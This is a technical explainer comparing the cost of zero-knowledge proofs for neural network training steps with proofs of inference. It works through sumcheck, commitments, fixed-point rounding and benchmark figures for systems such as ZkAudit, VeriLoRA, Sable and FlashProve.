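# The cost of proving neural network training compared with proving inference

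## What a proof of computation certifies and how its cost is measured

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In machine learning, the statement is about a computation. For example, a company can prove that a particular neural network produced a particular answer, or that a particular training procedure produced the network, and still keep secret the training data and the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

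Proving a computation takes far more work than running it. Most research so far concerns inference, the use of a finished network, where data pass through the layers once in a forward pass. Training repeats a longer computation many times. Each step consists of a forward pass on a batch of data, a backward pass that works out how each weight contributed to the error (the gradients), and an update that adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Whether anyone could prove how a large model was trained depends heavily on how much more work it takes to prove a training step than a forward pass alone.

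### Who would want a proof of training

The most typical customer for a proof of training is someone who pays another firm to train a model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a client who lacks the hardware to repeat the training and needs evidence that the delivered model came from the agreed procedure. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) considers a copyright owner who wants to know whether a developer trained on their works, when the developer regards the dataset as a trade secret.

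Governments have an interest too. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training for models with "systemic risk". *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that regulators rely on developers to report how many operations they used. The problem is harder between states. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, the political feasibility of agreements on AI can depend on whether each state can tell that the others comply.

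A trainer could satisfy all these people by giving them the data, the random seed and the final weights and letting them replay the run, but that would reveal everything the trainer wants to protect. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also considered multi-party computation, in which several parties compute jointly on data they keep hidden from one another. They estimated that training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating participants, might take up to 5 petabytes of communication, or $450,000 in cloud network fees. The remaining option is a trusted auditor, but often there is no auditor that both sides trust.

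### The statement behind the proof

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) sets out three requirements for any zero-knowledge proof. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), no prover can convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the exchange reveals nothing beyond the statement's truth (zero knowledge). In practice, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, who still have a negligible chance of succeeding with a false statement.

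The statement to be proved for inference is compact, since the weights are fixed and there is one input and one output. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. The provider publishes the output y and commitments to the weights θ and the input x. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes data without revealing it. The proof establishes that the provider knows a θ and an x that match the commitments and satisfy y = f(θ, x), where f is the network.

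A training statement describes a chain. The trainer commits to a dataset and to initial weights w₀, and declares an update rule G. The claim is that

wₜ₊₁ = G(wₜ, Bₜ) for every step t from 0 to T − 1,

where Bₜ is the batch used at step t, and that the published fingerprint of the finished model matches the weights after step T. For plain gradient descent, G subtracts from each weight its gradient times a learning rate, a small number such as 0.01. Optimizers such as Adam also keep two running averages for every weight. This optimizer state passes from step to step with the weights, so the statement has to cover it. Akgul, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, do this by tying each step's proof to a fingerprint of the state before the step and another of the state after it.

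In ZkAudit, a system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built, the trainer first publishes fingerprints of all the training examples. The trainer then draws the processing order from a public source of random bits, so they cannot choose a convenient one. Next, the trainer proves gradient descent one batch at a time, and finally publishes a fingerprint of the trained weights. An auditor can later check other properties of the same fixed data and model, such as whether the data contain a given work.

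A proof of training can be valid even if someone poisoned the examples before the trainer committed to them, because it shows only that the model learned from those examples. Some systems prove less and leave out the training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a committed, finished model attains a claimed score on chosen text. The computation needed for such an outcome proof does not depend on how long training lasted, but the proof does not show how the weights arose.

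### Commitments, sumcheck and the other building blocks

A commitment must hide the numbers behind it and bind the prover to them, so that the prover cannot later claim they were different. In a Merkle tree, a common construction, the prover hashes the entries of a table in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until a single value remains. Another method is to multiply each entry by a fixed point on an elliptic curve and add up the results, which requires millions of curve points for a large weight matrix.

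An opening is a later proof about values in the committed table. With a Merkle tree, the prover reveals an entry and the hashes that connect it to the top, about 20 for a million entries. Provers for large networks mostly use a more flexible kind of opening. They treat the table as a polynomial that passes through all the entries and open its value at a random point, which need not correspond to any entry.

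The sumcheck protocol makes such openings useful. It reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about the value of the summed polynomial at one random point. It applies to matrix products because each entry is a sum. Suppose the prover claims that the row (1, 2, 3, 4) times the column (1, 1, 2, 2) gives 17. Label the four positions with two bits i and j, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The formulas A(i, j) = 1 + 2i + j and B(i, j) = 1 + i reproduce the row and the column, so the claim is that A·B adds up to 17 over the four positions.

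The prover adds up over j only, leaves i as a variable X, and sends the polynomial 3 + 7X + 4X². The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 14, add up to 17. It then picks a random X, say 5, where the polynomial equals 138. To justify 138, the prover sends A(5, Y)·B(5, Y) = 66 + 6Y. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 138 (66 + 72) and picks Y = 3, which gives 84. Finally, the prover opens A(5, 3) and B(5, 3), which are 14 and 6, and the verifier checks that their product is 84.

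A prover who claimed 18 would have to send a wrong polynomial, such as 3 + 8X + 4X². At X = 5 that gives 143, a false value that the prover must then prove in the next round. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, and many real systems draw the random number from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so a wrong polynomial is very unlikely to match the correct one at the chosen point. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so a trillion terms need about 40. The basic protocol is not zero-knowledge, according to an introduction published by ZKProof (2020), so systems that need secrecy use a variant that masks the messages.

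Networks also contain non-linear functions, such as the exponentials in a softmax, that are hard to express with additions and multiplications. Proof systems handle these with a lookup argument. The system fixes a table of allowed inputs and their outputs in advance, and the prover shows that each input-output pair the network used is in the table. More lookups and longer tables both add to the prover's work.

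Table size in turn depends on how finely the system represents fractions. Most proof systems work in a finite field, which in the simplest case means whole numbers modulo a large prime. Fixed-point arithmetic represents fractions in this field by multiplying each one by a scale factor and rounding, so that with a factor of 1,000 the number 0.25 becomes 250. This rounding causes more problems in training than in inference. For example, a gradient of 0.03 times a learning rate of 0.01 is 0.0003, which rounds to zero at that scale, so the weight doesn't change. More precision makes proving slower. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues raised the scale factor from 2¹² to 2¹⁵, the time to prove gradient descent on a single image rose from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds.

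GPUs normally train in floating point, where rounding depends on the order of the additions, so a fixed-point proof certifies a slightly different computation from the one the hardware ran. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues find this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that a specific sequence of operations took place. The objection is much weaker if the trainer uses fixed-point arithmetic from the start and delivers the resulting model, but developers of frontier models do not train that way.

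The last building block is recursion, in which a prover proves that it has checked another proof. This is possible because checking a proof is itself a computation. If the proof of step 2 includes a check of the proof of step 1, it certifies both steps, and the prover can continue this way to the end of the run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses recursion to obtain a proof whose size and checking time do not depend on the number of steps. The prover must still prove every step, and recursion adds to that work.

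### Why provers are slow

GPUs have special units for multiplying matrices of 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Many proof systems use field elements about 256 bits wide, and multiplying two of them takes several operations on narrower integers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that provers left the matrix units unused until very recently. Newer systems use field elements of 31 to 64 bits, which take fewer operations to multiply.

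The volume of data is a separate problem, because the prover must account for all the values in the computation, including the intermediate ones, most of which an ordinary program discards as it runs. These values, called the witness, include weights, activations, gradients, optimizer state and helper values. For example, instead of dividing 17 by 5 inside the proof, the prover supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 2 as helper values, and the proof only has to establish that 17 = 5·3 + 2. Xia and colleagues cite a figure of about 2.9 terabytes for the total GPU memory allocated in proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is about 200 times what the weights occupy at 16 bits each. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

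The prover must then commit to this data. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) identifies committing to data and proving the data well-formed as the two tasks that dominate a prover's work. With one hash-based scheme, committing to a single table of 2²⁸ numbers and proving it took 463 seconds on a server processor. However, measurements by Xia and colleagues show that commitment and opening account for most of the work in some neural-network provers and very little in others.

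Finally, the prover has to move a witness that exceeds the GPU's memory to the host machine and back. In the same measurements, these transfers took at most 8 percent of proving time, so they were a smaller obstacle than memory capacity. A fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has, and ran on an 80-gigabyte one.

### Proof overhead and the training multiplier

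Verifying a proof usually takes so little time that only the proving time matters. ZkAudit's proofs take about 10 milliseconds to verify, whatever the scale factor. One exception is VeriLoRA, a prover for LoRA, which is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. Xia and colleagues found that VeriLoRA's verification took between 14 and 31 percent as long as its proving, so omitting verification would substantially understate the total time.

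Two ratios describe the prover's cost. Proof overhead is the proving time divided by the time of the plain computation, the same forward pass or training step without any proof, on comparable hardware. Justin Thaler used much the same definition in a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance*, an older article that put the overhead of general-purpose provers at a million or more. The training multiplier is the cost of proving one training step divided by the cost of proving one forward pass on the same batch with the same proof system. A system that is slow at everything can have a huge overhead and a modest multiplier. The two ratios are connected:

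training multiplier = (plain step time ÷ plain forward time) × (overhead of the step ÷ overhead of the forward pass).

If a proof system slows both computations equally, the multiplier is simply the ratio of the plain costs.

Few published figures give either ratio cleanly. *Community Proposal* (Benarroch, Nicolas and colleagues, 2020) drafted a benchmarking framework to make proof systems easier to compare. Six years later, Xia and colleagues still warn that the costs they collected from the literature are not directly comparable.

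Even in careful work, the most serious problems in measuring overhead come from the baseline, the time a step takes without a proof. Xia and colleagues timed VeriLoRA at 253 seconds for one step of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and report this as 11,100 times the baseline. The VeriLoRA paper reports a slowdown of about 1,000 times. Dividing 253 seconds by 11,100 gives a baseline of 23 milliseconds. But a forward pass alone takes about 2.9 × 10¹³ operations, which would take the A100 GPU used some 90 milliseconds even at its peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second. The 23 milliseconds therefore cannot be a full step and probably cover a single layer.

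For zkLLM, an inference prover, the mismatch seems to be in the opposite direction. The proof of one layer took 47.8 seconds, and the listed overhead of 249 implies a baseline of 0.19 seconds, about what all 32 layers would need at half the peak rate. The overhead of 11,100 for training is some 45 times the 249 for inference, but this difference is an artefact of the denominators.

Hardware differences also distort comparisons. Akgul and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per fine-tuning step, against 122 to 249 seconds for VeriLoRA, but they used two to four GPUs where VeriLoRA used one. Xia and colleagues could find no stated model size. Batch size also affects the results. VeriLoRA's proof for the 7-billion-parameter model took 38 seconds at 64 tokens and 253 seconds at 2,048, or 0.59 and 0.12 seconds per token. Opening the frozen weights takes the same time regardless of the number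 of tokens, so a larger batch lowers the time per token.

One-off commitments are the easiest part of proving to leave out of a measurement. DeepProve, another inference prover, needed 295 to 460 seconds of setup in tests by Xia and colleagues, more than the 270 seconds it took to prove a 64-token input. Leaving setup out is fair for a service that answers thousands of queries with the same weights, because one commitment covers them all. The same is true of the frozen weights in LoRA. But ordinary training changes the weights at every step, so the prover has to commit to them again each time.

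## One training step counted against one forward pass

A fully connected layer multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. This is simple enough that we can count by hand both the arithmetic in a training step and the numbers a prover has to commit to. A training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, whatever the batch size. It can also require the prover to commit to anywhere from twice to more than a hundred times as many new numbers as a forward pass does, depending mostly on the batch size.

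### The arithmetic of one layer

Let the input X have B rows and m columns. In an image network each row is one image, and in a language model each row is one token, so B counts all the tokens in the batch. The weights W have m rows and n columns. The layer computes

Y = XW,

which has B rows and n columns. Each entry of Y is a sum of m products, so the layer takes about 2Bmn operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. An activation function then acts on every entry. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

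For example, let X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let W have rows (2, −1) and (0, 1). Then Y has rows (2, 1) and (6, −2), and ReLU turns the −2 into 0.

The backward pass runs in the opposite direction. The layer above supplies a gradient for each activated output, which is the rate at which the error changes with that output. Suppose these gradients are (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.5). The trainer multiplies each one by the activation's derivative, which for ReLU is 1 where Y was positive and 0 where it was negative. This removes the 0.5 and leaves dY, with the rows (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0). Two matrix products follow, in which ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places:

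dX = dY·Wᵀ

dW = Xᵀ·dY

The layer below needs dX, which here is (0.4, −0.2) and (0.6, 0), for its backward pass. The weight gradients dW are (1.0, −0.2) and (0.5, −0.4), so plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would change the first weight from 2 to 1.99.

Each of these products also takes about 2Bmn operations. The total is 6Bmn, or 6 operations per weight and row, compared with 2 for the forward pass alone. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in a lecture at the University of Washington, derive the same total by following a single weight and a single batch element through both passes. For transformers, the architecture of most language models, the research group EleutherAI counts 2 operations per parameter and token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. The research institute Epoch AI points out that the first layer is an exception. It has no layer below it, so its backward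 pass skips dX and takes only as many operations as its forward pass. In a deep network this hardly changes the total.

The trainer still has to update the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average r of each weight's gradient g and another, s, of its square. With common settings, one step for a weight w is:

r ← 0.9r + 0.1g

s ← 0.999s + 0.001g²

w ← w − η·r̂ / (√ŝ + ε)

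Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero. On the first step this correction makes r̂ equal to g and ŝ equal to g², so the weight moves by almost exactly η whether the gradient is 1.0 or −0.2.

Adam's update takes roughly 15 operations per weight, however large the batch. The forward and backward passes together take 6B operations per weight for a batch of size B, so Adam adds about 16 percent at B = 16 and 0.2 percent at B = 1,024. Adam's square root and division are harder to prove because the proof works with additions and multiplications. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* handles the reciprocal square root with a lookup table and linear interpolation between its entries.

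The factor of three also applies to some of the prover's work. To prove a matrix product with sumcheck, the prover combines the rows and columns using random numbers, which takes about one pass over each of the three matrices. It then proves a single sum instead of repeating all the multiplications. The matrices in XW, dY·Wᵀ and Xᵀ·dY have the same three sizes, so proving all three products takes about three times as much work as proving one. Computing the witness also takes about three times as long.

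### Counting newly committed numbers

The number of values the prover must commit to grows differently. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that ReLU breaks the chain of additions and multiplications between one layer and the next. The prover therefore has to commit to the values before and after ReLU and prove separately that ReLU maps one to the other. In inference, these values are Y and the activated outputs, which total 2Bn numbers per layer. The weights need no new commitment because the provider committed to them beforehand.

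Training doubles this to 4Bn, because each of those values now has a gradient. (This takes m = n, so that dX is the same size as dY.) Every weight then adds four more numbers: its gradient, its new value and its two new Adam averages. That makes 4mn, and the ratio of training to inference is

(4Bn + 4mn) ÷ 2Bn = 2 + 2m/B.

For a layer with m = n = 1,024, the count looks like this:

| Rows in the batch (B) | New numbers, inference | New numbers, training | Ratio |
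|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 4,259,840 | 130 |
| 1,024 | 2,097,152 | 8,388,608 | 4 |
| 1,048,576 | 2,147,483,648 | 4,299,161,600 | 2.002 |

Batch size matters so much because all the rows share one set of weights. The prover commits once per step to the new weights and averages, however many rows the batch has. These per-weight numbers make up 98 percent of the training count at B = 16 and 0.1 percent at B = 1,048,576.

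In language models, each token counts as a row, which lowers the ratio. At a width of 4,096, typical of a model with 7 billion parameters, a single sequence of 2,048 tokens gives a ratio of 6, and 64 such sequences give about 2.06. Developers of the largest models train on batches of millions of tokens, which keeps their ratio close to 2. The ratio is highest for small image networks trained on a few images at a time, and these are also the networks that early proof systems could handle.

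Timings by Sun and colleagues give this some support. They tested a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. When they proved each training step separately, a step took 6.0 seconds with 16 images and 6.2 seconds with 64. Quadrupling the images thus added 3 percent to the proving time, while the formula's training count grows by 5 percent. The agreement is rough, since their prover commits to a somewhat different set of numbers and fixed GPU overhead would also limit the increase. But if most of the work came from the images, the time should have risen much more.

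The ratio also depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent has no running averages, so the prover commits to 2mn numbers for the weights instead of 4mn. The ratio becomes 2 + m/B, which is 66 instead of 130 at a width of 1,024 and a batch size of 16.

### From committed numbers to proving time

A ratio of 130 does not mean that a training step takes 130 times as long to prove, mainly because inference also requires per-weight work. In the inference prover of *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), for example, each proof has to open the reusable commitment to the weights. The formula leaves out these openings because it counts only new commitments.

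How much they matter depends on how much work it takes to open a table. If opening a table takes as much work per number as committing to it, and the prover opens every table it uses once, the ratio of training to inference at B = 16 and a width of 1,024 falls from 130 to about 10. If opening takes a tenth as much work, the ratio is about 35. VeriLoRA's figures suggest that opening can take even less. Xia and colleagues list one-off commitment times of 156 to 554 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and measured 11.5 to 12.4 seconds for opening the weights of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With large batches, the work of opening hardly affects the ratio, which stays near 2.

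The prover also doesn't have to commit to the weight gradients, because sumcheck can reduce a claim about dW at a random point to claims about X and dY. Leaving them out lowers the count from 4mn to 3mn and the ratio from 130 to 98. Elliptic-curve commitments allow a further shortcut that Merkle trees don't. As Sun and colleagues note, multiplying the commitments to two tables yields a commitment to their sum. A prover using plain gradient descent could therefore commit only to the rounded update and derive the commitment to the new weights from those to the old weights and the update.

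Range checks add further to the prover's work. When a prover multiplies two fixed-point numbers, the result contains the scale factor twice, so the prover must divide by it once and prove that the remainder lies within the allowed range. Sun and colleagues do this by splitting each value into binary digits, committing to the digits, and proving for each digit d that d(d − 1) = 0, which holds only for 0 and 1. Committing to a digit takes less computation than committing to a full-sized number, but each value has dozens of digits. Training requires these checks for gradients as well as activations, and for every weight at each rounding in the Adam update.

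With ReLU, the activation's derivative adds little proving work, because the digit that records the sign of Y determines both the output and the derivative. The derivative of a smoother activation is a separate curve, so it needs another lookup table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), later renamed VeriLoRA, extends lookup arguments to these gradients.

Based on both the arithmetic and the commitments, the training multiplier for large batches appears to be about 2 to 3. For small batches it could be 10 or 100, depending on the commitment scheme and how well the prover avoids unnecessary commitments.

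### Gradients in fixed point

Both estimates assume that handling a number takes as much work in a training step as in a forward pass. It often takes more in training, because gradients vary widely in size. Floating-point formats store an exponent with each number, so 0.00003 keeps as many significant digits as 300, but fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, so small values keep fewer digits. Sun and colleagues used a scale factor of 2¹⁶, which covers values from −32,768 to 32,768 in steps of about 0.000015. That is enough for most activations, but a gradient of 0.00003 is only two steps from zero.

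Adam makes this worse by squaring the gradient. If g is 0.001, then 0.001g² is 10⁻⁹, which rounds to zero at a scale of 2¹⁶, as does an ε of 10⁻⁸. If s, the average of squared gradients, starts at zero, the update then divides by zero. Keeping a value of 10⁻⁹ takes about 30 fractional bits. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* recommends 12 to 16 fractional bits, or perhaps 20 for larger models, to keep AdamW (a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step) stable. Even with 20 bits, the smallest non-zero value is about 10⁻⁶, so s would need its own scale factor.

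High precision also reduces the benefit of using small fields, a recent improvement in proof systems. A number with 16 integer bits and 20 fractional bits does not fit into a 31-bit field element, and the product of two such numbers does not fit into a 64-bit one. The prover then has to split each number across several elements and handle the carries between them. A 256-bit field can hold both the numbers and their products, but its arithmetic is slow.

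In ZkAudit, each additional bit of precision nearly doubled the proving time, because its lookup tables cover the whole range of values and double in size with each bit. Training proofs don't inherently scale this way. If a prover splits values into binary digits instead, another bit adds only one digit to each value.

The way a prover rounds matters as well. Ordinary integer division turns 18 ÷ 5 into 3, although 4 is closer to the true value of 3.6. To prove that b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest integer, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the equation

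2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 18 ÷ 5, the equation becomes 41 = 10·4 + 1, where 4 is the rounded quotient and 1 is the remainder r. The range check on r needs a larger lookup table than ordinary division does, but rounding to the nearest integer instead of rounding down raised the top-five accuracy of a small pre-trained image network from 59.1 to 70.4 percent. That test involved only forward passes. In training, rounding down would bias every update in the same way.

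Training an image classifier also requires a precise softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities. The prover can often skip this operation in inference, because it does not change which class has the highest score, but training needs it to compute the usual error gradient at the output, which is the predicted probability minus the correct one. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example with a scale factor of 1,000, where the exponentials of two scores are ½ and 1, stored as 500 and 1,000. The probabilities should be ⅓ and ⅔, but dividing 500 and 1,000 by their sum, 1,500, and rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. Dividing the sum by the scale factor first gives 1.5, which rounds to 2 and produces probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, both a quarter too low. They instead multiply the exponentials by the scale factor again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667.

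With these precautions and a scale factor of 2¹⁵, their fixed-point training and ordinary floating-point training differed in accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets, but these were short fine-tuning runs on small networks. Xia and colleagues list it as an open question whether number formats that suit proof systems preserve accuracy in training generally. If large models need much more precision in training than in inference, the multiplier will be higher than the one calculated from the counts.

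### Linking the steps and fixing the data

An inference proof is useful on its own, but a step proof is of little use unless its step starts where the previous one ended. Otherwise a trainer could prove 1,000 correct but unrelated steps. The count already includes most of the work of linking steps, because the commitment to the new weights and averages at the end of one step is also the starting point of the next. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the fingerprints that link the steps also cover the learning rate and a description of the batch, so the trainer cannot change the learning-rate schedule without detection. Combining the step proofs into a single short proof by recursion, as in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, takes additional computation that the count does not include.

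The proof must also establish that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the trainer did not choose it for convenience. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes two ways to do this. In public sampling, both sides derive the positions of the examples from a shared seed, and the trainer reveals the hashes that connect those examples to the root of the dataset's Merkle tree. In private sampling, the positions stay secret, and the trainer proves in zero knowledge that such hashes exist. The same system can enforce quotas, such as a limit on the number of examples in each language per pass through the data.

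With a million examples in the tree, a batch of 16 requires about 320 hashes. Even if each hash takes several hundred multiplications inside the proof, that is far less work than committing to the more than 4 million numbers of a single layer in the table above. The proof also has to derive any other random choices from a committed seed, such as which activations dropout switches off during training. Otherwise the trainer could try many random patterns and keep the one that produced the model they wanted.

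The number of hashes, commitments and proofs needed for a whole training run grows linearly with the amount of data and the number of steps. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that ZkAudit needs at most D + 4T of them for D examples and T steps.

### The number of steps

The number of steps affects the total work of proving a run far more than the multiplier does. If a run takes 100,000 steps and the multiplier is 3, proving it takes as much work as proving 300,000 forward passes on batches of the same size. Even if proving the backward pass and the update took no work, the prover would still have to prove 100,000 forward passes.

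Batch size also affects this number. Suppose a trainer processes 1,048,576 rows once, again with a layer 1,024 wide. In a single batch, the prover commits to about 4.3 billion new numbers for that layer. In batches of 16, training takes 65,536 steps and the prover commits to about 279 billion numbers, 65 times as many, although the rows and the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes are the same. The rows account for 4.3 billion numbers in both cases. The rest are weights, gradients and averages, which the prover has to commit to at every step.

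Trainers cannot take full advantage of this by making batches as large as possible. A single batch would update the weights only once, and a model needs many updates to learn. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely reduces the number of steps the model needs, so the trainer has to process and prove more rows for the same result.

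## Sable and FlashProve: the cost of proving inference in 2026

Proving a forward pass takes far less computation than it did two years ago. In a comparison with earlier systems, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that zkLLM, in 2024, needed about 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. The one-off commitment to the weights took another 986 seconds. Running the pass without a proof would take about a third of a second at half the A100's peak rate, so proving it took more than 2,000 times as long. Two systems published in November 2026, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, reduce this overhead to between about 40 and 200 times, depending on the baseline.

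### An exact integer model

When a language model runs in floating point, even the number of requests the GPU handles at once can affect the rounding. A tiny difference can change which token scores highest, and every later token depends on that choice. Solberg therefore defines an integer version of the transformer in which every rounding and sampling decision has one correct outcome. The server has to run this version because it is the one the proof covers.

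Activations are 24-bit integers between layers. Before a matrix product, the model rounds them to 8 bits, or whole numbers from −127 to 127, and the weights also have 8 bits. All the activations of one token share a power-of-two scale, as do all the weights in one column, so the model can add up the integer products exactly and apply the scales once at the end. Suppose a token has activations 0.5 and 1.5, stored as 2 and 6 at a scale of ¼, and a column has weights 0.375 and 0.125, stored as 3 and 1 at a scale of ⅛. The integer sum is 2·3 + 6·1 = 12, and 12 · ¼ · ⅛ gives the correct result, 0.375. The model uses fixed tables for the exponentials in softmax and for other non-linear functions.

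### Working in a 31-bit field

With such small inputs, Sable can work modulo a 31-bit prime p, which is about 2.1 billion. Each field element fits into one machine word, whereas zkLLM's are about 256 bits wide. However, numbers that exceed p could wrap around. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 4 leaves a remainder of 5, so a check modulo 7 would accept 5 as the product. A cheating prover could use such false equations to change the computation. Solberg rules this out by proving bounds for every operation. The longest sums in the linear layers have 32,768 terms and stay below 2²⁹, which is about a quarter of p.

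The number of lookups can cause the same problem. Sable's lookup argument adds up 1/(Z − a) for every looked-up value a, where Z is random, and compares the total with a similar sum over the table. If a prover used an invalid value a p times, the terms for that value would add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, and the check would miss them. A sequence of 16,384 tokens requires about 720 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable splits them into 726 groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

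Two billion possible values are also too few for the verifier's random challenges. Sable draws the challenges from larger fields, in which each element consists of four or eight 31-bit numbers, but keeps each witness value at 31 bits.

### One layer at a time

Solberg's main test model is Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers and 32.5 billion parameters. For 4,096 tokens, the witness contains about 83 billion numbers, excluding the weights. At four bytes each, these numbers take up about 330 gigabytes, but the GPU has only 96 gigabytes of memory.

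Sable never holds more than one layer's witness at a time. It first runs the model from first layer to last, committing to each layer's values. It then proves the layers in reverse, because sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into claims about its input, which is the previous layer's output. Sable recomputes most values when it needs them instead of storing them. This adds little time, since rebuilding a layer's witness took about 43 milliseconds in one of Solberg's tests, while proving a layer takes about a second.

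Most of the layers have the same structure, so the GPU can also record its instructions for one middle layer and replay them for the others. This cut the proving time for 4,096 tokens from 133 to 106 seconds. Other optimizations brought it down to 92.5 seconds.

### What Sable's proofs cost

Sable's proof takes those 92.5 seconds on a single RTX PRO 6000 GPU and costs 6.4 cents at a rental price of $2.50 per hour. Proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens together takes 253 seconds, 2.7 times as long as proving one, partly because they share the work on the weights. A single sequence with the same total number of tokens, 16,384, takes 398 seconds because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones.

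Solberg reports an overhead of 41x to 50x relative to an engine built for the integer model, which takes 1.86 seconds to read the prompt and generate 16 tokens. Standard software running the model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, is faster, so the overhead relative to it is about 90x.

These baselines include generating text token by token, which uses a GPU inefficiently. The proof doesn't have to do this, because the finished text is already known and one forward pass covers all of it. A training step also processes whole sequences at once, so the right baseline for comparison with training is the time to read the prompt alone. Solberg's integer engine takes 1.30 seconds to do this, which makes the overhead 71. Standard software takes 0.72 seconds in 16-bit floating point and 0.46 seconds in FP8, for overheads of about 130 and 200. Developers commonly train in 16-bit formats, so 130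 is probably the most relevant figure.

To compare systems that proved different models, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The result is 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, which is 40 to 64 times less. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and a higher clock speed. Also, unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't hide the weights.

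### Secrecy, proof size and accuracy

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals the committed weights at 153 random places in every table, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Its proofs are also large, between 106 and 477 MiB for the three models tested, and take 19 to 56 seconds to verify on one processor core. An auditor could handle such proofs, but sending one with every answer is impractical. Solberg plans to add a recursive layer that would make the proofs small and zero-knowledge, but has built only parts of it so far.

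The integer model is also less accurate than the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3 percent higher, while an FP8 version's is 0.7 percent higher. The integer model and the original agree on the most likely next token 86.3 percent of the time. The loss is smaller on standard tests. The integer model scores 81.8 percent instead of 83.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 88.0 instead of 88.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

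Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to integer models because companies serve their models in floating point, and an integer model would sometimes give a different answer. An honest provider could not then prove the answer it gave. Solberg avoids this by serving the integer model, which generates text as fast as the FP8 version when handling one request at a time and at 79 percent of the FP8 version's speed when handling 32.

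Song prefers to keep the floating-point model and prove only random samples of its computation, allowing for rounding errors. This weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation on every answer and still pass.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which researchers at Anthropic built with collaborators from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

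The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 to 17 billion for each token, and the prover's work depends mainly on the smaller number. Like Sable, FlashProve proves an integer version of the model and loads the weights into the GPU piece by piece. It uses a 64-bit field, and its proofs are zero-knowledge.

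On one H100 GPU, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the rate falls to 17 tokens per second for a single request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each proof is 18.78 megabytes, a small fraction of the size of Sable's, and that a 24-thread processor verifies it in about 17 seconds.

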